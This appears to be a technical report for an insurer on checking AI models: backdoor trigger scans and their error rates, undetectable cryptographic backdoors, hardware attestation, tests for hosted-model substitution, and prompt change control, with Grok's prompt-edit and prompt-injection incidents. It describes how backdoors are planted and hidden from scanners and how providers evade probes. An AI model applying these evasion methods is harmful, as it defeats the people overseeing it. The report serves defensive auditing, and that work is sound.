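False hits were a serious problem. Because 97% of random tokens made one model label harmful requests as safe, the trigger's top ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues had some success separating triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly changes in the input affected the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. A planted trigger bypasses refusal and weakens this link more than most jailbreaks do. Discarding every candidate that left the link above 80% of its normal strength removed most false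 hits and kept nearly all the real triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 70% in one place and 80% in another, and a test with a cut-off fixed in advance would be more convincing.

The benchmark also includes models triggered by a subject rather than a special word. One kind responds negatively whenever a prompt concerns Elon Musk. Hughes and colleagues say that no search over tokens would reveal this to a tester who didn't already suspect the name. The insurer has an advantage because it has a list of every garage, broker and supplier that could profit, and can test the model on each name.

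Searching for a trigger by its meaning is less advanced. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known bad action to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". Their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What a clean result means

Real scanners sometimes flag a clean model. Let *f* be the chance of that, with *p* still the chance of a backdoor before the test and *d* the chance that the test catches one. After a pass, the chance of a backdoor is

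*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Imagine 10,000 models, of which 1% have backdoors, and two scanners that each wrongly flag 5% of clean models.

| | Scanner that catches 90% | Scanner that catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Backdoored models passed | 10 | 70 |
| Clean models flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Clean models passed | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Chance of a backdoor after a pass | 0.11% | 0.74% |
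| Chance of a backdoor after a flag | 15% | 5.7% |

A pass from the better scanner cuts the risk to about a ninth of what it was, while a pass from the weaker one cuts it only to about three quarters. But both scanners pass about 94% or 95% of all models, so a company that chose the weaker one would nearly always have a clean result to publish.

Even with the better scanner, about 85% of flagged models are clean, because clean models are much more common than backdoored ones. The insurer should stop using a flagged model while it investigates, but shouldn't announce that the model has been compromised. If a different test with the same error rates also flags the model, the chance of a backdoor rises to about 77%, provided the two tests make their mistakes independently. Running the same scanner again adds little, because it will probably repeat any mistake it made the first time.

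Microsoft's results leave *f* very uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about half the time, and even a true rate of 20% is compatible with the result. With a catch rate of 88% and a prior chance of 1%, a flagged model would have a 47% chance of being compromised if *f* is 1%, but only about 4% if *f* is 20%. Testing a few hundred clean models would remove most of this uncertainty.

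Nobody knows the right value of *p* either. The 1% is only an illustration, so the insurer should not publish a figure that depends on it, such as "99.89% safe". The insurer can publish the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which readers can apply to their own starting estimate.

### Why a careful attacker changes the numbers

A catch rate measured on planted backdoors applies to real ones only if the two are similar. Researchers usually plant short triggers with obvious effects because these are easy to make and score. Attackers have different priorities, and they can download a public scanner, run it on their own model and keep retraining until it passes. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is helped by backdoors that respond to partial triggers, but they say an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore these. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two cues at once, one of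 which might be a company name that never comes up in the developer's tests.

Some experiments have included attackers who adapt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks tokens by the traces fine-tuning leaves in the weights. Three kinds of attacker tried to hide those traces deeper in the network. The original method recovered eight of their 12 triggers, and a revised version recovered all 12. But the revision addressed the weakness these attackers had exposed, so the next attacker might do better against it.

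Hughes and colleagues tried hiding backdoors by training models to match the original on every input that lacked the trigger. This worked for changing tone in most of the smaller models, whose tone turned negative about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. It mostly failed when the aim was to stop a model refusing harmful requests, and it badly damaged an 8-billion-parameter model. These problems make hiding a backdoor harder, but a patient attacker could discard the failed models and release one that worked.

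Detection rates can fall even when attackers don't adapt. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and another earlier scanner on the team's own models, both detected fewer backdoors than their developers had claimed. The team has a rival scanner, which may have biased the comparison, but such drops are common in security testing.

Suppose half of all backdoors come from careless attackers and half from careful ones, and a scanner catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. It then catches 50% of backdoors overall. If the prior chance of a backdoor is 1%, a model that passes the scan has a 0.53% chance of containing one. The scan is still worth running because it makes simple attacks much less likely to succeed, but nine in ten of the backdoors it misses come from careful attackers, whom the insurer has most reason to fear.

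### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the extreme case, an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves. "Efficient" here means roughly that the test finishes in a feasible amount of time. Any such test is almost exactly as likely to flag a clean model as a backdoored one. In the notation above, *d* is almost equal to *f*, so a pass barely changes the risk.

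The theorem has two versions, which cover different models and different testers. The more general one uses digital signatures and applies to a tester who can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. For example, a fraud classifier might read 200 numbers from each claim. The attacker adds a hidden check on whether the last digits of those numbers form a valid signature under a private key that only the attacker has. If they do, the classifier approves the claim. On any other claim it behaves exactly as before. A tester who can't forge signatures has practically no chance of finding a claim that activates the backdoor. The method works on any classifier, though someone who could read the whole model might notice the signature check.

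The stronger version applies even when the tester can read the weights and the training data. But the researchers proved it only for particular methods that learn from "random features", where the developer transforms each input using randomly chosen functions and trains a model on the results. The attacker uses the agreed data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. If somebody else chose those numbers and could confirm that the developer had used them, this attack would fail.

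Both versions assume that certain cryptographic problems are too hard to solve in practice. Most experts accept such assumptions, and much of online security relies on them. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions. They proved that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable, so their result does not show that testing is pointless.

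*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes backdoors planted through poisoned data from those that check for a valid signature. Someone who plants poisoned web pages cannot write a signature check into the model. The model learns a rough association from examples, and such associations leave traces. In the scanner experiments, models repeated the poisoned text and responded to fragments of the trigger. A signature-based backdoor would do neither, because a partly correct signature is invalid.

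The theorem's white-box version doesn't cover large language models as developers train them today, but nobody has proved that these models are immune. Whoever trains the model poses the greatest threat, because they have the control the theorem assumes. For the insurer, this means the base model's developer and, above all, the outside provider. The insurer can only query the provider's model, and no number of queries could rule out a backdoor of this kind.

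### What the insurer can test and write

The insurer can run four kinds of test, and each finds different things.

| Test | Where it can run | What it suits | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical claims with different names | Assistant and hosted model | Favouritism towards a firm on the insurer's list | Firms not on the list; rare trigger phrases |
| Open-ended questioning by a person or another model | Assistant and hosted model | Slants and conditions that come up in conversation | Narrow conditions; models trained against disclosure |
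| Trigger scan | Assistant only | Short fixed phrases that produce a fixed response | Triggers based on topic or context; varied responses |
| Comparison of the fine-tuned model with the base model | Assistant only | Unexpected changes made during fine-tuning | Anything already in the base model |

The insurer should test the compressed model files it uses to serve customers, and the report should list their hashes. Otherwise a partner can't tell whether the insurer tested the model it is running.

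The insurer also needs its own catch rate, because no published figure comes from an insurance assistant. An engineer outside the testing team could repeat the fine-tuning to make 20 copies with planted backdoors and 20 clean ones, then mix them up. Some of the backdoors should be triggered by a topic or by two cues together, and the engineer should have a week with the tests to try to evade them. If the testers catch 12 of the 20 and wrongly flag one clean copy, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few copies the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Using the 60% estimate, a pass would lower a 1% prior chance of a backdoor to about 0.42%.

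After a clean test, the insurer may write:

"Between 8 and 20 June 2026 we tested the model files now serving customers for hidden behaviour triggered by short phrases and for favouritism towards 300 named firms. We found neither. The same tests caught 12 of 20 backdoors we had planted in copies of the model, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean copies. They could miss a backdoor designed to evade them."

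The insurer may not shorten this to "our model has no backdoors" or "our model passed a backdoor scan". The second claim is true but leaves out the eight planted backdoors that the tests missed. For the hosted model, the insurer can say only that it asked the service a stated set of questions on stated dates and saw no sign of favouritism in the answers.

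## Showing customers which model is running

The insurer found no favouritism when it questioned the hosted model in June, but that result applies in July only if the same model is still answering. The insurer sends each hard case to the provider with the name of the model it wants, and the text it gets back doesn't prove which model wrote it. A provider can save money through model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one it claims to serve. The substitute might be smaller, older or more heavily compressed.

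There is good evidence that some resellers substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) reports that the audit found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers, and that 45.83% of the endpoints it checked (addresses at which a service offers one model) failed an identity test. The sample was only 24 endpoints from three resellers, according to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), so 11 failed. In one case a small open-weight model answered in place of GPT-5. The insurer buys directly from its provider, so this failure rate is a poor guide to its risk, but the audit shows that customers can go a long time without noticing a substitution.

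The insurer's brokers also can't see which weights the insurer's assistant is running. In both cases, the company running the model can offer proof of which weights it is using, or the customer can test the model's answers.

### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation is a statement about what a machine is running, signed by the chip itself. Suppose the insurer rents servers that support it and wants a broker's software to confirm that the assistant uses the approved model. The exchange has six steps:

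1. The insurer publishes the expected measurement in a transparency log. A measurement is a hash of what the machine loads, which here should cover the serving software, its settings and the 14 model files.
2. As a server starts, the chip hashes each component and stores the results where ordinary software can't rewrite them.
3. The broker's software sends the server a random number, so that the server can't pass off an old reply as a new one.
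4. The chip signs the measurement, the random number and a fresh public key. It signs with a private key that the manufacturer built in.
5. The broker's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the one in the log.
6. If they match, the software encrypts the customer's question with the fresh public key and sends it. If they don't, it sends nothing.

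The last step ensures that only the server that passed the check can decrypt the question. Without it, the insurer could use one server with the claimed model to answer checks and send the real questions to another server with a different model.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known service of this kind is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. Apple designed it mainly for privacy, but the same mechanisms are also relevant to integrity. One requirement in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is that no one has privileged access while the system runs, so even staff fixing a serious outage can't bypass the protections or load extra software to give themselves more access. Another is that an attacker should not be able to single out a particular user's data, which also makes it harder to give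 one person a tampered model while everyone else gets the genuine one.

Willison (2024), a software developer, highlighted Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. Apple publishes the software image of every production release and records it in a transparency log. The device encrypts the key to its request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can open it, according to a passage of Apple's announcement copied on ComputerBase, a German technology site. According to an extract from Apple's security guide on ConductAtlas, a part of the server's chip called the Secure Enclave signs these measurements and checks the software as the server starts.

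Apple's software on the phone makes the comparison, so the phone's owner has to trust Apple to have written the check honestly. Outsiders can examine the server software, though. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the programs and run them on a Mac. On the Mac, the programs run with demonstration models, so researchers learn more about the software around the model than about the model Apple's customers use.

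The security company Trail of Bits raised a related concern when Apple announced the service. Its *PCC* (2024) cites the cryptographer Matthew Green, who found it unclear which machine-learning code Apple would open to auditors. It also mentions the company's own "Sleepy Pickle" attack, which swaps a model's weights as a program loads them. If the chip measured the software before that point and never measured the loaded weights, the attestation would still look correct. Customers should therefore ask whether the measurement covers the weights, the system prompt and the routing rules.

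Other companies have since built similar services. Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute that November. Meta uses processors from AMD and graphics chips from NVIDIA, so its users rely on those makers' signatures. Google, like Apple, uses chips it designed itself. Meta arranged for an outside company to keep the log of approved software, and Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its system. A log kept by an outside company is more useful than a review for detecting later changes, because a review describes the system only as it was when the reviewers saw it.

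### What a valid attestation leaves open

A poisoned model passes attestation, just as it can carry a valid signature, because the published hash and the chip's measurement both come from the poisoned weights. Unlike signing alone, attestation provides evidence that the approved files are in use, not just stored on the disk.

The hosted model is harder to verify because its measurement is a hash of files that no customer has seen, so the insurer can't tell from the hash whether the provider has named the model honestly. The insurer can still check whether the hash has changed since last month and, if the provider uses a public log, whether other customers are getting the same model. These checks would reveal silent updates, which are probably a more common problem for the insurer than fraud.

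Attestation also depends on the chip's signing keys staying secret. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on protected servers. In each, someone with access to the machine fitted a cheap device between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from an up-to-date Intel server for less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign a false attestation that passes the normal checks. TEE.fail also showed that this undermines attestation for NVIDIA's graphics chips, because that attestation relies on the processor beside them.

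Intel and AMD replied that they didn't design these protections to stop physical attacks of this kind, which fairly describes their published terms. Attestation is still strong evidence that a system hasn't been tampered with by a remote intruder, or by an engineer who can log in but can't enter the data centre. It is much weaker evidence for anyone whose main doubt is about the company that owns the data centre, because that company could open its own servers. If the insurer rents machines from a large cloud company, a broker who suspects the insurer can take some comfort that the insurer's staff can't physically access the machines.

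### Proving the computation and signing the answer

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted chip. The provider commits to its weights in advance, much as if it had published their hash, and supplies a mathematical proof with each answer that those weights produced it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. The main obstacle is the time needed to produce each proof. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof itself was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer methods and hardware may well have reduced that time, but a live service has to reply in seconds, and the hosted model is probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. For now, such proofs are better suited to occasional spot checks. They also can't detect poisoning, because a poisoned model's answers would pass the same check.

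Guan's AEX proposal adds far less overhead because it is designed to prove much less. The provider adds a signature to each response that ties it to the customer's request. If someone between the customer and the provider alters the request, or cuts short or reorders the response, the signature check fails. An intermediary that is allowed to make changes, such as removing personal details, adds a signed receipt for each one. Customers can also require a signature, in which case a service that can't supply one must return an error.

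Guan is unusually clear about what the signature doesn't show. It doesn't prove that:

- the answer is true;
- the provider added no hidden prompt, retrieved documents or policy rules;
- particular weights or hardware produced the answer;
- the customer can see every intermediate version of an answer that a permitted company has altered;
- those permitted alterations were sensible.

If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the signer vouched for that request and response. AEX wouldn't stop the provider from substituting a cheaper model and signing its answers. But the insurer would have a record that the provider couldn't later deny, which could matter in a dispute over a claim. So far Guan has tested a prototype on local machines.

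*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the provider cooperates with an auditor beforehand. Many hosted models show a short summary of their reasoning beside the answer. For each approved model, the auditor picks a secret set of words and trains an add-on that makes the summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor counts the words in a published summary to check whether the counts fit the model the provider named. In the team's tests, this reliably identified substitutes from other model families and sizes, and it needs no access to the provider's servers at the time of the check. But it covers only the summary, so a provider could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out requires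 attestation or some other link between the two.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

If the provider offers no proof, the customer can compare its answers with those of a copy known to be genuine. Two answers from the same model usually differ, because the software picks each word partly at random, so comparing single answers is useless. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers and ask whether both could have come from the same source. Their method is a two-sample test:

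1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the service, then does the same with the trusted copy, using the same settings. In the experiments the prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and the answers were up to 50 tokens long.
2. To score how alike two answers to the same prompt are, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token.
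3. The distance between the two sets is *A* + *B* − 2*C*. Here *A* is the average likeness among the service's own answers, *B* is the average among the copy's answers, and *C* is the average between one set and the other. If both sets came from the same model, the distance should be close to zero.
4. The tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles, measures the distance again, and repeats this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester flags the service.

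With the 95% threshold in the last step, a service that behaves exactly like the copy will still be flagged 5% of the time. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but more dishonest services would go undetected.

In simulations, the test detected a median of 77.4% of alterations such as compression and hidden watermarks. It detected every complete swap between different models, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters of the swaps between some closely related models. It also detected fine-tuning, even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

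In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that claimed to serve Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than $1. They flagged 11 endpoints; chance alone would account for one or two. A flag meant only that the answers differed from those of Meta's published weights, which compression or a faulty setting could cause. However, some endpoints differed from the genuine model more than a completely different model would have. The results are now two years old and concern models that newer ones have replaced, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is today.

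### Newer tests

Several methods from 2026 use shorter answers or different evidence. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing randomly. When Bruckner asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 strongly favoured 47. He put ten such questions, in four languages, to 165 models and used the pattern of answers as a fingerprint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model chooses from short lists, 50 times for each of five questions, and the counts are compared with those recorded from a trusted endpoint.

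Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the claimed model on their own machine and measure how surprising it finds each answer from the service. For every token they take the surprise *s*, subtract the amount *H* that the model would expect on average, and add up the differences. They then divide by the typical random variation in that total:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²,

where σ² is the variance of the surprise at each token. Before counting the odd answers, they adjust one setting, the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. This absorbs shifts that affect every answer together. They then count the answers with *z* above 3, which form the "tail" in the method's name. A substitute tends to produce individual answers that stay surprising whatever the temperature.

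Wang and colleagues look at which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. In each of 20 situations, they offer it several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and record which one it picks. Models have stable preferences, apparently because tool use is now part of their training. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) tests long conversations. At each turn, Tian sends the same conversation to the official model four times and ranks the service's reply with the four official ones by how typical each is of that model.

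| Test | Size and cost of one audit | Errors in its developers' own experiments | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruckner: one-word answers | About 120 requests; a few cents at most | 10.6% false alarms and 10.6% misses; 7.3% of each with the full set of questions | A trusted endpoint for the same model |
| Miao and colleagues: choices from lists | 250 requests; $0.003 to $0.048 | Over 99.5% of decisions correct for each of four models examined closely | 5,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint |
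| Mei and colleagues: surprising answers | 200 requests; under $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics chip | At most 6.9% false alarms on any of 26 honest endpoints; at least 69% detection in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of requests went to a substitute | The claimed model's weights |
| Wang and colleagues: tool choices | 1,000 requests; under $1 | All 630 pairs of different models told apart; no false alarms in 36 comparisons of a model with itself | A trusted copy or endpoint |
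| Tian: replies within a conversation | 16 calls to the official model over four turns; about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet | 5.6% false alarms; 81% of substitutes detected | Access to the official model |

The table can't show which test is best, because each team used different models and a different kind of substitution. Bruckner's error rates look the worst, but he tested far more models than the others did. His error rates are still too high to justify accusing a provider of dishonesty. If one endpoint in twenty were dishonest and a test had false-alarm and miss rates of 7.3%, around 60% of the endpoints it flagged would be honest.

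All these tests need a trustworthy reference. A customer of a reseller can use the developer's official service, and a customer who rents an open-weight model can download the weights. The insurer buys a closed model directly from its developer, so it has no independent reference. Gao and colleagues suggest using the service's own earlier answers instead. That can reveal a change, but if the provider was already serving a substitute when the insurer collected those answers, every later comparison will pass.

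### Why an honest provider can fail

The tests compare behaviour, which depends on more than a model's weights. Wang and colleagues added a system prompt to five models and changed nothing else. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged three of the models when the prompt was a single space, and four when it was an ordinary customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. Across three prompts of different lengths, it gave 10 false alarms in 15 comparisons, while the tool-choice test gave one. Fifteen comparisons are too few to establish a precise rate, but the difference is large enough to favour the tool-choice test where a provider adds its own instructions.

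Such instructions seem to be common. Wang and colleagues compared the number of input tokens reported by 75 endpoints with the number expected under each model's official format. The numbers didn't match for 44% of the endpoints, in some cases because the service had added a hidden prompt. The insurer can make the same check whenever it can calculate how many tokens its request should contain.

Sampling settings can also make an unchanged model fail. For example, many services discourage a model from repeating itself, which changes its word choice. Mei and colleagues account for this by setting their threshold so that a range of normal settings would pass. When they left the repetition settings out of that range, their test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits. Miao and colleagues found that style instructions had large effects on some models. DeepSeek's model failed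 at least 99% of the time after instructions such as "answer in lower case", even though nobody had replaced it.

A compressed model is an altered copy, and whether it counts as substitution depends on what the provider told the customer. Statistical tests can't settle that question, and they may not detect the compression either. Endpoints with heavily compressed weights nearly always passed Mei and colleagues' test when the answers were short.

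A long conversation also changes a model's answers. Tian found that Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, chose 3 as its "random digit" 94% of the time in a new conversation, but chose 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged all nine models he tried, each at least 55% of the time, when he compared answers from long conversations with a reference from new ones. Tian's own test avoids this by giving the official model the same history. If the service is running the official model, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking. It would come last one time in five by chance, so a single last place is weak evidence, but four in a row would happen by chance in only about one in 625 conversations.

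Testers can reduce false alarms by accepting a wider range of normal behaviour, but they then catch fewer substitutions. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated Gao and colleagues' test to accept every setting they considered legitimate, it detected none of the cases in which a substitute model handled 10% of requests. Mei and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to adapt the older test to a small budget, so the comparison may be unfair to it. The trade-off still exists, but a provider can make a sensitive test possible by documenting its settings.

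### When only some requests go to a substitute

A provider can try to avoid detection by sending only some requests to the substitute. If it sends 5% of them, chosen at random, the chance that all *n* test questions go to the genuine model is 0.95 to the power *n*. With 59 test questions this is about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one reaches the substitute.

The insurer's chance of detecting the substitution is lower than 95%, because it would have 59 plausible answers, about three of them from another model, and would not know which three. Mei and colleagues' results show how much harder it is to recognize substituted answers than to sample them. With 200 requests and 5% substitution, about ten answers came from the substitute. Their test flagged the substitution between 0% and 96% of the time, depending on the two models and the length of the answers, and the middle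 of the range was about 55%. Substitutes from other model families were the easiest to catch. The hardest was the previous version of the claimed model, running on its developer's own platform and writing long answers. The test flagged it at most 7% of the time, even when it handled a quarter of 400 requests.

The tool-choice test is also unreliable when a service mixes models. Wang and colleagues simulated a service that used GPT-5.4-mini for some of the requests it should have sent to GPT-5.4. The test missed the substitution even when the smaller model handled 60% of the requests. It had caught every complete swap between these models, so detecting complete swaps doesn't show that a test can detect partial ones.

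The calculation also assumes that the provider can't recognise a probe. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of probes of several common kinds, including questions about the model's identity and requests for random numbers, while mistaking 1% of real users' messages for probes. A dishonest provider could use such a classifier to send probes to the genuine model. The insurer should therefore write its own probes that look like ordinary claims questions and keep them private. It can disguise them further by sending them at the same times and rates as normal traffic.

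A reseller can also save money by switching models halfway through a conversation. Services usually charge for the whole conversation again at every turn, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, a reseller that switched after the fourth turn saved between 52% and 61% of the bill. The substitute also picks up the style of the earlier replies. When DeepSeek stood in for Claude Sonnet from the beginning, a classifier detected 97% of its replies, but it detected only 72% after a mid-conversation switch. Testers who send only single questions would miss the switch.

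With cryptographic proofs, an auditor can detect a substitute model from a single answer it wrote. The provider would sign every request and answer as it goes, and the auditor would later pick 59 at random and demand a zero-knowledge proof for each. The provider can't produce a valid proof for an answer that the substitute wrote. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take about 15 hours of computing, which is slow but not unreasonable for a quarterly audit. The provider would have to agree to this in advance, and the proofs for a larger model would take longer.

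### What the insurer can offer its brokers

The insurer can give much better evidence about its own assistant than about the hosted model. It can run the assistant on attested servers and let brokers' software refuse any server whose measurement isn't in the log. If that costs too much, it can lend a copy of the weights to a broker's engineer under a confidentiality agreement. She can then run a two-sample test comparing the copy with the live assistant, using her own questions and the assistant's real system prompt and settings for both. The insurer should switch off retrieval or give both the same documents, because a different price list would also change the answers.

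For the hosted model, the insurer should first ask whether the provider has an attested version of the service and what its measurement covers. If not, the insurer can record a reference on the day the contract starts and run a short test every week. Miao and colleagues' method would need 5,000 requests for the reference, which cost less than $1 for the models they priced, and 250 for each weekly test. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest provider would fail two or three weekly tests a year. After a single failure, the insurer should repeat the test with new questions and ask the provider whether it has changed anything before considering whether to tell brokers that the provider has cheated.

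After a quarter without an unexplained failure, the insurer may write:

"Our provider says it has served us the same version of its model since 1 April 2026. Each week we sent the model 250 test questions and compared the answers with those we recorded on 1 April. We found no lasting difference. These tests would probably detect a different model if it answered every question, but could miss one that answered only a small share. They cannot show that the answers we recorded on 1 April came from the model the provider named."

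## Detecting unauthorised changes after launch

Even if a broker has good evidence of which model weights are in use, the advice it receives may have been tampered with, because someone can rewrite the system prompt or a price list without changing the model. These parts also change for legitimate reasons, some of them every day, so the insurer can't recognise an unauthorised change unless it has a record of all the authorised ones.

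### Controlling each kind of change

The insurer writes down how often each part of the system should change, how to check it and what to do if the check fails.

| What can change | Expected changes | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | A few a year | Hashes at loading and every night | Stop that server |
| System prompt and routing rules | Most weeks | Hourly hash of what the server is using | Restore the approved version |
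| Settings, such as answer length | Monthly | Hourly comparison with the approved file | Restore the approved settings |
| Serving software and tools | At each update | Nightly version check; test questions | Return to the last version |
| Price lists and policy wordings | A few a month | Nightly hash against the legal team's copies | Switch the assistant off |
| Suppliers' guides | Most days | Sender, date and differences for each new version | Withdraw the guide |
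| Notes on customers | Every conversation | Permitted fields; link to a conversation | Delete the note |
| Hosted model | Unknown | Weekly comparison with recorded answers | Retest and ask the provider |

Prompts, routing rules and settings go into a version-control system, which keeps every earlier version and records who changed it and when. A new version goes live only after two people besides its author have approved it. Software has to enforce this by rejecting any version without both approvals. Otherwise, an engineer with the right password can skip the review. An AI coding agent may propose an edit but can't approve one. In an emergency, one person may restore the last approved version but not introduce new text.

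The standing instructions the model receives may differ from the approved ones in the version-control system. The insurer should therefore hash the instructions after all the software that assembles them has run. The server also records this hash with every answer, so the insurer can detect even a ten-minute edit between hourly checks and find out which customers it affected.

Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logging and insider-threat programmes, among other defences for AI infrastructure. The insurer can send its logs to an account under a different administrator, where its engineers can add entries but not change them. An intruder might stop the logging instead, so a missing entry should also raise an alarm. For each answer, the log records the time, the model and prompt hashes, the settings, the documents retrieved and the tools used. It can leave out the customer's words to avoid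 storing most of the sensitive information twice.

### What happened after xAI tightened its controls

An unauthorised edit that users noticed in May 2025 affected Grok's answers for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of these answers and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. VentureBeat noted that xAI didn't identify the person responsible or explain how the edit got past review. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed the February incident on an unauthorised change, so the May edit was at least the second in about three months.

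xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and let the public comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints xAI's explanation that an update to code that fed into the bot, made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, had brought back old instructions. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI identified the responsible lines through ablations, removing parts of the prompt and testing what changed.

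The promised measures had mixed results. xAI didn't claim that anyone had bypassed review this time, so extra checks against unauthorised edits may have been irrelevant. Publishing the prompts helped a little. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had added an instruction about "politically incorrect" claims to the public prompts over the 4 July weekend, before the offensive posts. But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about offending people was missing from the published history. He blamed xAI's manual updates to the public copy and recommended automating them.

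Monitoring is of limited use if the team can't switch the system off quickly. xAI said it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm, so at least three hours passed before xAI disabled the bot.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts. But in September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, listed the prompt collection as last updated on 18 November 2025. It seems more likely that the public copy was out of date than that nobody had changed a prompt in nearly ten months.

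Prompt controls also don't stop attacks contained in other text the model reads. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* describes how users put false accusations against Musk in their profiles in August 2026 and got Grok to repeat them publicly. The explanation in the headline came from Grok, whose own account is poor evidence of the cause, and xAI had made no formal statement.

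The insurer can avoid the problem Willison identified by showing its staff a copy of the prompt that comes directly from the live server rather than from an employee.

### Asking the same questions every hour

Hashes won't reveal that an approved software update has made the assistant worse, so the insurer also has to test the assistant's behaviour. It writes 200 questions and sends them every hour by the same route customers use, each in a new conversation. Of these, 120 have a single correct answer, such as the excess on a standard policy. Another 60 are claims that differ only in the name of the garage. The remaining 20 cover unrelated topics such as opening hours, where an unprompted recommendation would stand out, as Grok's remarks about South Africa did.

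Before launch, staff run the set of test questions 50 times on the approved version and record how often it gets each question wrong as the baseline. When a price changes, the people who approve the new price also approve the new expected answer. An insider could change the assistant in small steps and have the baseline reset after each one, so staff should also compare every new baseline with the original. Someone outside the engineering team keeps a further 50 questions secret, in case the insider has written a prompt that makes the assistant answer the regular ones normally.

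### Setting the alarm

An hourly check runs 720 times in a 30-day month. If each run has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, the insurer can expect about seven a month (720 × 0.01 = 7.2), and the chance of a month with none is below one in a thousand. Staff who have dismissed that many false alarms will probably be slow to investigate the next alarm.

The easiest remedy is to repeat the test with reworded questions after any failure and call an engineer only if it fails again. If false alarms in the two runs are independent, this reduces them to about one every 14 months. It also delays detection slightly. If a single run catches a certain change 60% of the time, two runs in a row will both catch it 36% of the time, so the average number of hourly checks needed to detect it rises from 1.7 to 2.8. But the runs often won't be independent. For example, if somebody updates a price list but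 not the baseline, both runs will raise a false alarm.

The baseline also helps the insurer choose a threshold. If the approved assistant gets an average of four questions in 200 wrong, and its mistakes are independent, it will get ten or more wrong in about 0.75% of runs and nine or more in about 2%. Either threshold would catch an edit as crude as the one to Grok. However, an edit that corrupted the answer to just one question would raise the average only to about five, and a threshold of ten would catch it in only about 2% of runs. One error from a short list of serious ones, such as misquoting the standard excess, should therefore be enough to trigger the second run.

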